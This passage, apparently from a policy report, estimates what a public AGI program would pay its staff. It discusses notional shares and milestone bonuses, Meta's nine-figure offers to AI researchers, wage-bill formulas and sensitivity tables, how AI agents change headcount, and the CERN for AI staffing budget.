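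A good index would be hard to build. Cameron describes Anthropic as one of the few "pure-play" AI companies, so an index of listed companies would either depend heavily on Anthropic or include companies such as Google that make most of their money elsewhere. No single researcher could do much to move the index, so notional shares should create less pressure to rush than a lab's own stock. The bigger problem is that notional shares give public employees a stake in their competitors. If the program overtook the private labs, the index might fall and the program's staff would lose money, whereas they might gain by passing useful discoveries to the labs. For this reason, conflict-of-interest rules might treat notional shares much like real ones.

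Milestone bonuses would tie the reward to the program's own results. SpaceX did this before its IPO, giving Elon Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards, Gerut reports. Both awards require the company to reach certain market values, and one also requires a human colony on Mars. A public program could instead promise each of 1,000 researchers $5 million when its AI passes a set of tests. With a 40% chance of success, the expected cost is $2 billion, but the government would need $5 billion available in case the program succeeded. By the same formula as before, a researcher with $1 million of other wealth would value the bonus at $500,000, a quarter of its $2 million expected cost.

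These bonuses create the strongest pressure for haste. If each of 1,000 staff gets $5 million once the system passes, anyone who finds a reason to stop is costing their colleagues $5 billion. A deadline would make this worse. The program could hold back part of the money until the system had run safely for some years, and have outsiders judge the results. Even then, it should probably pay its safety evaluators and auditors the same amount whatever the result. The bonuses may not make people work much harder anyway, because one person among 1,000 has little effect on whether the program succeeds.

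Prizes would pay only the people who solve a particular problem. This limits the government's cost but leaves most of the risk with researchers, so prizes are a poor replacement for ordinary pay. If a program with 1,000 researchers offers ten prizes of $100 million, each researcher's expected share is $1 million. But by the formula, a 1% chance of winning $100 million is worth only about $10,000 to someone who has $1 million. People who enjoy long shots would value it more, though few would give up a lab salary for it. Prizes could also lead teams to hide ideas from one another and announce results too early. They would work better as an occasional bonus for results that others can check, such as finding a serious security flaw, and the program could discourage early announcements by judging entries several years later.

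## Nine-figure offers to individual researchers

A few AI researchers earn far more than any lab's average. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, top compensation reached about $500,000 by 2017, and packages for leading software engineers passed $700,000 around 2023. In June 2025, after Meta's Llama 4 models received a lukewarm response, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began recruiting a new team called Meta Superintelligence Labs, mostly from rival companies. According to press reports, the largest offers were worth $100 million or more in the first year alone.

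### What Meta offered

Nobody has published any of these contracts. Listed US companies must disclose pay only for a few top executives, so the figures for researchers come from journalists' unnamed sources and from competitors. Meta disputes several of these figures.

The most believable figures are for two researchers who took jobs at Meta, which makes the reported amounts more plausible but doesn't confirm them. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, agreed to $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). Meta offered Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's AI models team, more than $200 million over several years, and Apple did not try to match it, according to 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple's head of foundation models more than $200M*,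 which relies on Bloomberg's reporting.

Bloomberg's sources described the packages as a salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, with the shares as the largest part. According to TipRanks's summary of the same report, much of the money depends on performance targets and years of service, so a recruit who leaves early may lose some of it. The exact proportion paid in stock is not public. If stock made up three-quarters of a $200 million package and Meta's share price fell by 40%, the package would be worth $140 million. Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, reports that the stock often vests immediately, which is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account. The terms may have varied from person to person.

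The most famous and most disputed offer is the one Meta reportedly made to Andrew Tulloch, who had spent 11 years at Meta before he joined OpenAI and then co-founded a startup, Thinking Machines Lab. According to Startup Daily's *YEAH BUT NAH*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that Meta had offered him $1 billion, which could have risen to more than $1.5 billion over at least six years. Reuters reporter Chandni Shah notes that the higher figure assumed top bonuses and "extraordinary stock performance". A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, called the description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous".

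Tulloch turned the offer down, then joined Meta that October. The terms he accepted are not public and may or may not have resembled the earlier offer, as NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed* points out. Calcalist's later *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* says Meta hired him with the $1.5 billion package, but there is no evidence that it did.

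Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the broadest claim, saying on a podcast that Meta was making "giant offers to a lot of people" on his team, with signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in annual pay. That would total more than $500 million per person over four years, well above any other reported offer except Tulloch's. Altman was competing for the same staff and may have been exaggerating, or counting one large first-year payment as both a bonus and a salary. According to Axios, Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, said it was "fake news" that they had received a $100 million signing bonus. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, accused Altman of dishonesty for implying that everyone was getting such offers, but does not seem to have denied that a few people were.

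The table converts the reported totals into annual averages.

| Recipient | Reported total | Length | Average per year | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matt Deitke | $250 million | 4 years | $62.5 million | Joined Meta |
| Ruoming Pang | More than $200 million | Several years | About $50 million if paid over 4 years | Joined in July 2025 |
| Andrew Tulloch, before extra bonuses and stock gains | $1 billion | At least 6 years | Up to $167 million | Declined; joined later on undisclosed terms |
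| Andrew Tulloch, best case | $1.5 billion | At least 6 years | Up to $250 million | As above |
| Unnamed recruits | Up to $300 million | 4 years | Up to $75 million | Unclear; Meta disputes the figure |

Part of the $1.5 billion depended on Meta's share price rising after the grant, so the figure is a poor guide to the expense Meta would have recorded. Payments can also vary from year to year, which the averages don't show. If Deitke did receive $100 million in the first year, the other three years would average $50 million.

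### How many people got such packages

Palazzolo and Huang reported in *What Zuckerberg's New AI Team is Good At* that Meta had hired two executives and 14 researchers for the new effort by early July 2025. That September, a visitor to TBD Lab, the unit at the center of the effort, saw a couple of dozen researchers at work, according to Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. Zuckerberg said he wanted "50 or 70 or whatever it is, top researchers" in an interview that Siegler quotes in *Meta's AI Relativity Theory*.

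Not all of them received nine figures. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the typical offer for the new team at $200 million over four years, and The Decoder (2025) placed Pang's package around the middle of Meta's range. But Palazzolo and Huang expected the first 16 hires to cost Meta hundreds of millions of dollars. If that means less than $1 billion in total, the average package was under $63 million, although they may have excluded stock that vests later. Woo, in *Inside the Great AI Talent Auction*, quotes someone Zuckerberg had tried to recruit, who mentioned a $25 million offer.

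A reasonable guess is that 10 to 25 people accepted packages worth $100 million or more from Meta in 2025. The evidence is strong for only two named people. At $50 million a year each, 10 to 25 people would cost Meta $500 million to $1.25 billion a year.

Hundreds of Anthropic employees may also hold nine-figure fortunes, but mostly because its share price rose. Anthropic never had to offer them $100 million.

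### Why a company might pay this much

Zuckerberg explained the offers by saying that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do "whatever it takes" to hire the best people to use it. If a lab spends $40 billion a year on compute and a researcher finds a way to get the same results with 1% less, the lab saves $400 million a year, more than six times Deitke's average annual pay.

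To break even, a researcher has to save enough of the compute budget to cover their extra pay. At $62.5 million a year, Deitke would have to save about 0.16% of a $40 billion budget, and someone paid $250 million a year would have to save about 0.63%. These are small improvements for AI research, where a better training method can save far more than 1%.

This calculation overstates the researcher's value, though, because it assumes nobody else would have done the work. Suppose the improvement applies only to training, which takes half the compute budget, and a colleague would have found it six months later anyway. The researcher then saves the lab $100 million that year instead of $400 million. If the researcher had only a one-in-four chance of finding the improvement, the expected saving is $25 million, well below what Deitke is reported to earn. But some researchers find several improvements,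 and some improvements let a lab release a better model before its rivals, which could be worth much more than the compute they save.

Even a large saving doesn't explain high pay unless few people can produce it. An electrician who keeps a data center running protects billions of dollars' worth of equipment but earns an ordinary wage because many other electricians could do the job.

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen gave two reasons why people who are slightly better than their competitors earn vastly more in some markets. Lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, so several mediocre singers don't add up to one great one. Technology also lets one performer serve a huge audience at little extra cost, so the best singer can take most of the market.

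A good research idea is worth more to a lab with more compute, because the same idea can improve a training run of any size. Suppose one researcher would save 1% of a lab's compute and the next best candidate would save 0.8%. The better researcher is worth $2 million a year more to a lab that spends $1 billion a year on compute, and $80 million more to one that spends $40 billion. If only one lab spends $40 billion and the others spend $1 billion, the larger lab can hire the better researcher by paying a little over $2 million a year more than the next best candidate would get. If a second $40 billion lab starts bidding, that premium can rise to $80 million.

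That is roughly what happened when Meta entered the market. It had committed up to $72 billion to AI facilities in 2025, according to NewsNation, but was short of people who had trained frontier models.

Rosen's theory works best when buyers can tell who is better, which is much harder in a research team than at a concert. Suppose five researchers each contribute an essential part of a change that saves a lab $400 million. Each could fairly claim to be worth $400 million, since the whole saving would disappear without them. But those claims add up to $2 billion, so the lab can't pay each researcher the full value of their contribution.

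An outside employer knows even less about what a researcher is worth. TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta's star AI recruit, is leaving* notes that Tulloch's website says he helped train GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. But large teams built all three models, and a résumé can't show how they would have turned out without him. When several labs guess a researcher's worth, the one that guesses highest tends to make the hire and has probably guessed too high.

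Some of the money pays for more than research. According to Bloomberg's sources, Meta paid larger signing bonuses to people who gave up valuable startup stock. A well-known recruit may attract others. Mark Lee and Tom Gunter, who had worked for Pang at Apple, also went to Meta. Buying a company for its staff is also expensive. NewsNation reports that Google signed deals worth $2.7 billion with Character.AI and $2.4 billion with Windsurf to secure researchers.

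### What the money had bought by late 2026

Large offers did not always work. Shah reports that Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines in 2025. None had accepted by the time news of Tulloch's offer broke that August. In spring 2026, however, Meta hired at least five of the startup's founding members, according to TNW. Luke Metz, another Thinking Machines co-founder, left OpenAI for Meta that August, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting.

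Pang left Meta for OpenAI in February 2026, after about seven months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. If Meta had spread $200 million evenly over four years, he would have earned about $29 million of it. The actual figure could be much lower if no stock had vested before he left, or higher if he kept a large signing bonus.

Tulloch stayed for about eleven months. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) broke the news on September 9 and reported that he had delayed leaving until Meta launched Muse, its new AI assistant. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was going to Anthropic, but neither company had confirmed this at the time. His reasons are unknown.

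The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, about ten months after Meta hired Alexandr Wang to lead the effort. In October, Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, its most capable models. The independent tester Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, 2026). This comparison doesn't include Muse Wonder Full. The smaller Muse Ember scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task, so Meta has made more progress on price than on capability.

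Meta therefore has competitive models again, but not the best ones. It is hard to know how much the expensive recruits contributed to this, because Meta was also buying far more compute. In April 2026 it raised its forecast for that year's capital spending to as much as $145 billion, according to Fortune, about twice what it had committed to AI facilities in 2025.

Two of the three researchers with the best-known offers left within a year, but this is weak evidence that the offers failed. Because the press covers famous people's departures and not their colleagues' decisions to stay, three cases are a poor guide to the team's overall turnover. Senior researchers were also leaving other companies. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August 2026 with three senior colleagues to found a startup. Much of the money Meta offered depended on staying, so Meta didn't necessarily pay for years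 of work it never got. If Tulloch's eleven months of work saved even 1% of Meta's compute, he was probably worth a very large salary.

The strongest sign that the offers failed is the gap between Meta's models and the leading ones. The offers probably helped if Meta wanted to catch up quickly, but by late 2026 they had not put it in the lead or given it a stable team.

Early exits would do more damage to a public AGI program than to Meta. A researcher who leaves takes knowledge of what works to the next employer, and a program with national security aims could lose secrets. The program could spread payments over more years to encourage researchers to stay, but Meta's packages already rewarded staying, and Pang and Tulloch left anyway.

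### Whether a public program needs them

The compute argument applies to a government as well as to Meta, since saving 1% of a $40 billion compute budget frees $400 million for either. A government program that starts with no experienced staff would be in an even weaker position than Meta was in 2025, and would have good reason to want people who have already trained frontier models, whom TNW describes as a small group.

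A government program might not need many such researchers. By June 2026, Zuckerberg was saying that one or two dozen strong researchers could be enough for major advances (Çıtak, 2026, *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs*). A year earlier, he had wanted 50 to 70. But a small team at Meta can rely on thousands of other engineers and a large computing operation, and a new program would have to assemble both.

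The pay the program would have to offer depends on who else is bidding. If the private labs stayed independent, the government would have to beat their offers. If it brought the labs into a single project, as Berg and Ho assume when they add up the available compute, Meta and OpenAI would no longer be bidding against each other, and the premium for the best researchers should fall. Some of those researchers might then retire or move abroad, but they would have fewer $50 million offers.

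Researchers and engineers just below the top cost far less. Lutz reports that Meta's best-paid research engineers earned up to $440,000 in base salary in 2025, and that stock and bonuses could double or triple that. That comes to about $0.9 million to $1.3 million a year, close to Anthropic's average spending per employee. Pang's package would average $50 million a year over four years, enough for a program to hire about 38 people at $1.3 million each.

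Rosen's comparison with singers suggests that thirty-eight good engineers may not replace one exceptional researcher. Still, OpenAI did not have to match Meta's largest offers across its whole staff. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that OpenAI paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, on top of its generous stock awards, and let new employees' stock vest sooner. Most people who build frontier models seem to be available for a few million dollars a year, even if their best-known colleagues are not.

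The bidding has probably made this group more expensive to hire too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) argues that even a moderately talented AI specialist can now expect to earn tens of millions of dollars, which makes government work harder to justify. That figure seems exaggerated, given what Meta pays its engineers, but people who hope for such an offer may be reluctant to join a program that could never make one. Some researchers already have enough money that they care more about where they work than about pay. One of them asked Woo, "Why would you go to a less advanced lab just for money?"

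A public program would probably do best to hire mostly less expensive staff and reserve a few very large packages for people who have led frontier training runs. It could make progress without any of those people, but it would repeat mistakes the labs have learned to avoid. On a $40 billion compute budget, each wasted month costs over $3 billion. The program could also recruit people before companies start bidding for them. Deitke, for example, worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab in Seattle, before Meta offered him $250 million.

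## Estimating the program's annual wage bill

A program that hires mostly ordinary lab staff and a few very expensive researchers has to pay both groups and cover the cost of recruiting them. Its annual wage bill is

*W* = Σ (*n* × *c*) + *m* × *p* + *R* ÷ *L*.

The sum Σ runs over groups of staff, such as researchers, engineers and security officers. The letters stand for:

- *n*, the number of people in a group, averaged over the year
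- *c*, the annual personnel cost of one of them, including whatever the government pays in place of stock
- *m*, the number of people on top-tier packages, meaning individual offers worth tens of millions of dollars or more (*n* leaves these people out)
- *p*, the average annual cost of a top-tier package
- *R*, the one-off cost of recruiting the whole staff, including signing bonuses, moving expenses, background checks and any unvested stock the program replaces
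- *L*, the number of years an average recruit stays

Suppose a program has 2,000 ordinary staff. Of these, 1,400 are researchers, engineers and safety specialists who cost $1.9 million each a year, near the middle of the believable range for Anthropic's technical staff. The other 600 are guards, auditors and administrators at $250,000 each. All 2,000 together cost $2.81 billion a year. Ten top-tier packages at $50 million each add $500 million. If recruiting costs $200,000 per person and people stay for four years, it adds $100 million a year, for an annual total of about $3.4 billion.

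Nobody knows the right mix of staff in advance, so using one average cost per person is simpler. At Anthropic's average of $1.29 million, the same 2,000 people would cost $2.58 billion, about 8% less than the detailed estimate. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how many people the program needs.

### How many people a program needs

Leading labs were small until recently. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, a month before it released GPT-4, and 770 later that year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 in the same year, and the Canadian company Cohere from 150 to 275. So a few hundred people could build a leading model at the time. The core team in Aschenbrenner's scenario is also a few hundred people. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft's data centers, so its headcount left out many of the people who kept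 the computers running. GPT-4 is also far behind the models a program would now have to match.

The labs grew. According to Contrary Research, Dario Amodei said in November 2024 that Anthropic had gone from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year, then deliberately slowed hiring to maintain quality. "Talent density beats talent mass," he said. Less than two years later, Anthropic had 5,300 employees.

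The workforce-data company Revelio Labs estimates headcounts between those dates. Its *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives 1,929 employees for the second quarter of 2025 and 4,747 for the second quarter of 2026. Its estimates for earlier dates look too high. It gives 729 for the end of 2023, compared with Pasricha's figure of 300, and 1,341 for the end of 2024, when Anthropic had about 940. The latest estimate fits better with the 5,300 employees Anthropic disclosed for September 2026. If that estimate is right, Anthropic averaged about 5,000 employees in the third quarter and spent about $1.36 million a year on each, only 5% more than the published ratio.

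Three program sizes seem worth costing. A program of 300 people would be a core research team that leaves nearly everything else to contractors. A program of 5,300 would be as large as Anthropic. A program of 2,000 would be roughly a frontier lab without its commercial side, and seems the most plausible of the three for a government that wants to train its own models but not sell them.

Job advertisements give a rough idea of how large that commercial side is. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analyzed the roles labs were advertising in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Research made up only 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

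These percentages describe the jobs the companies were advertising, which may not match their existing staff, and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. Researchers probably make up a larger share of existing staff than of advertised jobs, because the labs hired researchers before they had much to sell. If between 17% and 31% of Anthropic's current employees work in sales and related jobs, that is about 900 to 1,600 people. A government program could do without most of them, and without some of the product teams. OpenAI, for example, was advertising 15 jobs on a consumer device.

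Some of the commercial staff would be harder to drop. Denain and Hutcheson found that 11% of Anthropic's open roles and 17% of OpenAI's involved helping customers put AI to use. If a government wanted its agencies to use the program's models, it would need people to give them the same help.

The program would also need staff that a company needs fewer of or none at all, including guards, people to process security clearances, and the auditors, risk monitors and technical board members that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. Some work that labs now buy from outsiders might have to move inside, because a secret program could not easily give it to ordinary contractors. Of the four labs that Denain and Hutcheson studied, only xAI was openly hiring people to label training data, with 27 open roles in human data. Anthropic uses outside partners to design and build data centers, and vendors to supply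 some of its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice.

There are no good public figures for how many security and oversight staff a program would need. But these staff should not add much to the wage bill, since 300 of them at $250,000 each would cost $75 million a year. Delays in researchers' security clearances could cost more. If 1,000 researchers at lab-average pay each had to wait three months for a clearance before starting their real work, the government would pay them about $320 million while they waited.

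### Three sizes at two pay levels

The table multiplies each headcount by each of two average costs, then adds $2.5 billion for 50 researchers at $50 million a year each. The higher average is Anthropic's. The lower one, $250,000, is an illustrative full cost for a public employee, not taken from any government's pay scale.

| Ordinary staff | At $1.29 million each | At $250,000 each | At $1.29 million, plus 50 top-tier packages | At $250,000, plus 50 top-tier packages |
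| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | $0.39 billion | $0.075 billion | $2.9 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 2,000 | $2.6 billion | $0.5 billion | $5.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 5,300 | $6.8 billion | $1.3 billion | $9.3 billion | $3.8 billion |

In the smallest program, with 300 ordinary staff on public pay, the 50 people on top-tier packages would receive 97% of the wage bill. If the ordinary staff earned the lab average instead, the top 50 would still receive 87%. In a program as large as Anthropic that paid Anthropic's average, their share would be about 27%.

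Fifty is a high estimate. Despite trying very hard, Meta probably persuaded only 10 to 25 people to accept packages worth $100 million or more in 2025. With 20 such people, the extra cost would be $1 billion, and the 2,000-person program at lab-average pay would cost $3.6 billion.

### Which input matters most

The program would cost $5.2 billion a year with 2,000 ordinary staff at $1.29 million each, 50 top-tier packages at $50 million each, recruiting costs of $200,000 per person and an average stay of four years. The next table changes these inputs one at a time.

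| Input | Low value | Total | High value | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary staff | 300 | $2.9 billion | 5,300 | $9.6 billion |
| Average cost of ordinary staff | $250,000 | $3.1 billion | $2 million | $6.6 billion |
| Number of top-tier packages | 0 | $2.7 billion | 70 | $6.2 billion |
| Annual cost of each package | $10 million | $3.2 billion | $62.5 million | $5.8 billion |
| Recruiting cost per person | $50,000 | $5.1 billion | $2 million | $6.1 billion |
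| Average stay | 8 years | $5.1 billion | 1 year | $5.5 billion |

Headcount affects the total most, changing it by $6.7 billion from one end of its range to the other, mainly because the range is so wide. A 10% increase in headcount adds about $270 million, and a 10% increase in average cost adds almost the same amount. But frontier-lab pay is fairly clear, whereas a program could sensibly have 300 people or 5,300, depending on what the government wants it to do.

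The high value for average cost, $2 million, is roughly what OpenAI seems to spend per employee. The high value for package size, $62.5 million, is the annual average of Deitke's reported package at Meta. Seventy is the top of the range Zuckerberg gave for how many researchers he wanted.

The figure in the recruiting row could be much higher if the program bought out unvested stock, which would cost about $4 billion a year for every 1,000 average Anthropic employees.

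Changing one input at a time can also mislead, because the inputs tend to change together. A government that wants 5,300 people quickly may have to pay each of them more, and at $2 million each the total would be about $13.4 billion. A program with only 300 people would probably hire more senior staff, so its average cost per person could also be well above $1.29 million.

### Turnover and rising pay

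There is little evidence on how long frontier researchers stay. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* lists 33 direct moves by 31 researchers between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab from January 2025 to late August 2026. That is about 20 moves a year, which would be a tiny fraction of these companies' research staff. But the list includes only publicly reported moves and leaves out people who left for other companies, universities or retirement. BestHub unofficially counted about 94 engineers at Anthropic who had come from OpenAI or DeepMind, but they arrived over the company's whole history. Neither number gives a turnover rate, so the four-year stay used above is a guess that matches the usual stock vesting period.

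For ordinary staff, the guess about turnover hardly affects the wage bill. If people stay for four years, a program with 2,000 of them must replace 500 a year and spend $100 million recruiting them. If each job stays empty for three months, the program saves about $160 million in pay, so turnover makes the wage bill smaller. Turnover would still hurt the program, which would lose experienced people and leave expensive computers underused, but those losses appear elsewhere in the budget.

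Turnover matters more for top-tier packages that pay a lot in the first year, as Deitke's reportedly did with up to $100 million. If 50 researchers with similar packages all left after a year and the program replaced them on the same terms, it would spend $5 billion a year instead of about $3.1 billion. Shifting more of the pay to later years would avoid most of the extra cost.

Rising pay would increase the cost of every employee. Employing 2,000 people at $1.29 million each would cost $2.6 billion in the first year. If pay grew 20% a year, the fourth year would cost $4.5 billion, and the four-year total would be $13.8 billion, compared with $10.3 billion if pay stayed flat. If pay grew 50% a year, the fourth year would cost $8.7 billion.

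Even 50% may not be an extreme assumption, since Anthropic's cost per employee seems to have roughly doubled between early 2025 and early 2026. That increase came largely from stock awards during an exceptional rise in the company's value, so it probably won't recur every year. Pay could also fall if AI companies' shares do badly. A public program that sets its budget several years ahead would have trouble adjusting to large changes in pay, so it would benefit from a large reserve or an annual pay review.

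### How AI agents change the headcount

AI agents already write much of the code at frontier labs. According to a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The State of AI, correcting a viral post about the figure, points out that it is a share of code, not of engineers. It does not mean that Anthropic could now manage with a fifth of its staff.

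Revelio Labs estimates that Anthropic had about two and a half times as many employees in mid-2026 as a year earlier. Over much the same period, agents became a large part of its workforce. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Employees also produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person. The same individuals produced more as they adopted new AI tools, so the increase did not come only from hiring better people.

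Anthropic could use the extra output because its business was growing so quickly. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people in depth, and found that they were getting much more done, partly by taking on tasks they had previously neglected.

A public program without customers would have less reason to keep growing. If it only had to build one system, better AI agents might let it do so with fewer people. But the amount of research to do isn't fixed, and a program racing other labs would probably use its agents to run more experiments, as those labs do.

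People also have to check what the agents produce, and Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents write would take half of the working week. Employees have built tools to monitor the agents so they can handle more output without reading every line. A public AGI program might be less willing to accept unread work, since it would have stronger security requirements and, if it followed Hastings-Woodhouse's recommendation, a separate audit staff.

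The mix of people Anthropic hires is changing faster than the number. Junior positions now make up a smaller share of its technical hiring, and managers emphasize judgment and autonomy more than technical expertise. A similar shift in the government program would reduce the savings from a smaller staff. Suppose agents let the 2,000-person program run with 1,000 ordinary staff, but they are more senior and cost an average of $1.9 million each instead of $1.29 million. Halving the headcount would then cut their total cost by only about a quarter, from $2.58 billion to $1.9 billion. With the 50 top-tier packages and recruiting costs included, the whole wage bill would fall from $5.2 billion to about $4.5 billion.

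The agents also cost money, but that cost belongs under compute. *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, its monthly value passed the company's monthly personnel cost excluding stock. The 250-fold growth works out to doubling about once a month, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports the same recent pace for coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, also valued at customer prices.

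These values are far above what the agents cost to run, as Neely notes, because Anthropic does not pay itself retail prices. If Anthropic's use grew at a steady rate, the value in September would have been around 30 times the value in April, or several billion dollars for the month. That is probably more than Anthropic spent on all its compute. A government that bought access from a lab might have to pay closer to the customer price, though a large buyer could presumably negotiate a discount. Replacing people with agents would then save the government less than it saves Anthropic.

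The labs expect to go much further. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", or have its AI do the research needed to build better AI. He notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. If the plan works, a program might need only a few hundred people to set goals, check results and keep the system secure. At $1.9 million each, 200 people would cost $380 million, and the top-tier packages would be most of the wage bill. It is unclear whether those packages would still be worth paying. A great researcher who directs thousands of agents could be even more valuable, or the agents might find the same improvements without one.

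Assuming that agents will cut the headcount by much would be risky for a program that starts in 2027, because the labs have so far used them to do more with a growing staff. Promising thousands of people permanent jobs would also be a mistake, because the program may need a very different workforce by 2030. Fixed-term contracts would let the program hire a large staff now and change it later, though people on them might want higher pay.

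### The staffing budget in the CERN for AI plan

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published one of the few staffing budgets for a public frontier lab. In *CERN for AI* (2024), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues propose a European institution that would pool money and researchers as CERN does for particle physics. They assume 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 each, or €1.5 billion a year. Over three years, staffing would take €4.5 billion of a €31.5 billion budget.

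At the exchange rate at the time, about $1.10 to the euro, average pay is $550,000 per person and the annual wage bill is $1.65 billion. Paying the same 3,000 people Anthropic's average would cost $3.9 billion a year, more than twice as much.

Juijn and colleagues do not explain how they chose the €500,000 figure. It is a little more than the roughly $450,000 that Anthropic spends per employee, excluding stock. The plan therefore offers about what a frontier lab pays in cash and benefits, and almost nothing to replace the shares. This assumption was more reasonable in 2024, before Meta began its recruiting campaign and when Anthropic's shares were worth much less.

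Replacing the stock would push the plan over its budget of €30 billion to €35 billion. At Anthropic's average, three years of pay for 3,000 people would cost about €10.6 billion, raising the project's total from €31.5 billion to €37.6 billion. The plan also has no separate allowance for top-tier pay packages. Fifty packages at $50 million a year each would cost about €6.8 billion over three years, more than the entire staff budget.

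The institution might not need to match the labs' pay so closely. Juijn and colleagues want it to pursue 3 to 10 research programs on less popular approaches to trustworthy AI, rather than compete with American companies at their current methods. They hope that access to about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips will attract researchers. Academics who cannot get enough compute at their universities might well accept €500,000 to work there, but people who already have plenty at OpenAI or Anthropic would have less reason to.

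A later version of the plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), makes the headcount harder to interpret. It keeps the total of €30 billion to €35 billion, including about €25 billion for data centers, but proposes that program directors fund outside research groups as well as the institution's own teams. If a university employs some of the researchers, their wages would appear in the institution's accounts as grants. A government comparing this plan with a frontier lab would have to add those researchers to both the headcount and the wage bill.

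The plan's estimate of €4.5 billion for staff in the first three years may also be too high, because it assumes that all 3,000 people start on the first day. If the institution hired them at a steady rate over 18 months, it would spend about €3.4 billion. Hiring at that rate would still be fast by European standards. Petropoulos and colleagues cite EuroHPC, the EU body that manages shared supercomputers, which missed its recruitment target in 2023. It hired 21 people that year, for a total of 36, and blamed a shortage of administrative staff and difficulty finding rare specialists.

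## Payroll beside the cost of compute

Staff pay would make up about 14% of the CERN for AI budget at the rates the plan assumes, and about 28% at Anthropic's average. Neither share is negligible, but the plan would buy much less compute than the leading labs do, and the share of spending that goes to staff depends heavily on how much compute they have.

### Research staff in the cost of earlier models

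*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of developing OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Pay for research and development staff, including stock, made up 29% to 49% of each model's cost. Hardware made up 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. Staff therefore cost 41% to 96% as much as compute (hardware and energy combined).

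The developers had not published these costs, so Cottier and colleagues estimated them. For staff, they took the contributors listed in each model's research paper, estimated how much of a full-time job each had done, and multiplied by pay and by the length of the project. For every model except Gemini Ultra, they assumed that a typical contributor did 20% of a full-time job, with a range of 5% to 80%. They put typical pay at $330,000 a year, including stock, benefits and payroll tax. For compute, they estimated the cost of the final training run and multiplied it by 1.2 to 4 to cover experiments and failed attempts. They counted only the value that the chips lost while in use, because a lab can use the same chips again.

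The estimated staff share of GPT-4's cost depends heavily on how much time contributors are assumed to have spent on it. The GPT-4 paper listed 284 contributors. If each spent 20% of their time on the project, they would equal about 57 full-time staff and cost $19 million a year. If the project took two years, staff would cost about $37 million and hardware roughly $90 million, making staff 29% of the combined cost. If contributors worked half-time, the staff share would be 51%.

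Without stock, the staff share falls to about 20–33%. Gemini Ultra had the highest share, but Cottier and colleagues think it was unusual, because Google makes its own chips cheaply and the Gemini paper listed 941 contributors. They also warn against applying these shares to future models. Their figure for typical pay is about a quarter of what Anthropic now spends per employee, and the labs' compute bills have since grown from millions of dollars to tens of billions.

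### What AI companies now spend on staff and compute

Company accounts give a more direct measure. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that in 2025 compute took 57% of spending at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai, both Chinese developers, and 70% at Anthropic. Staff took 15% at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai, which both had to publish detailed accounts to list their shares in Hong Kong.

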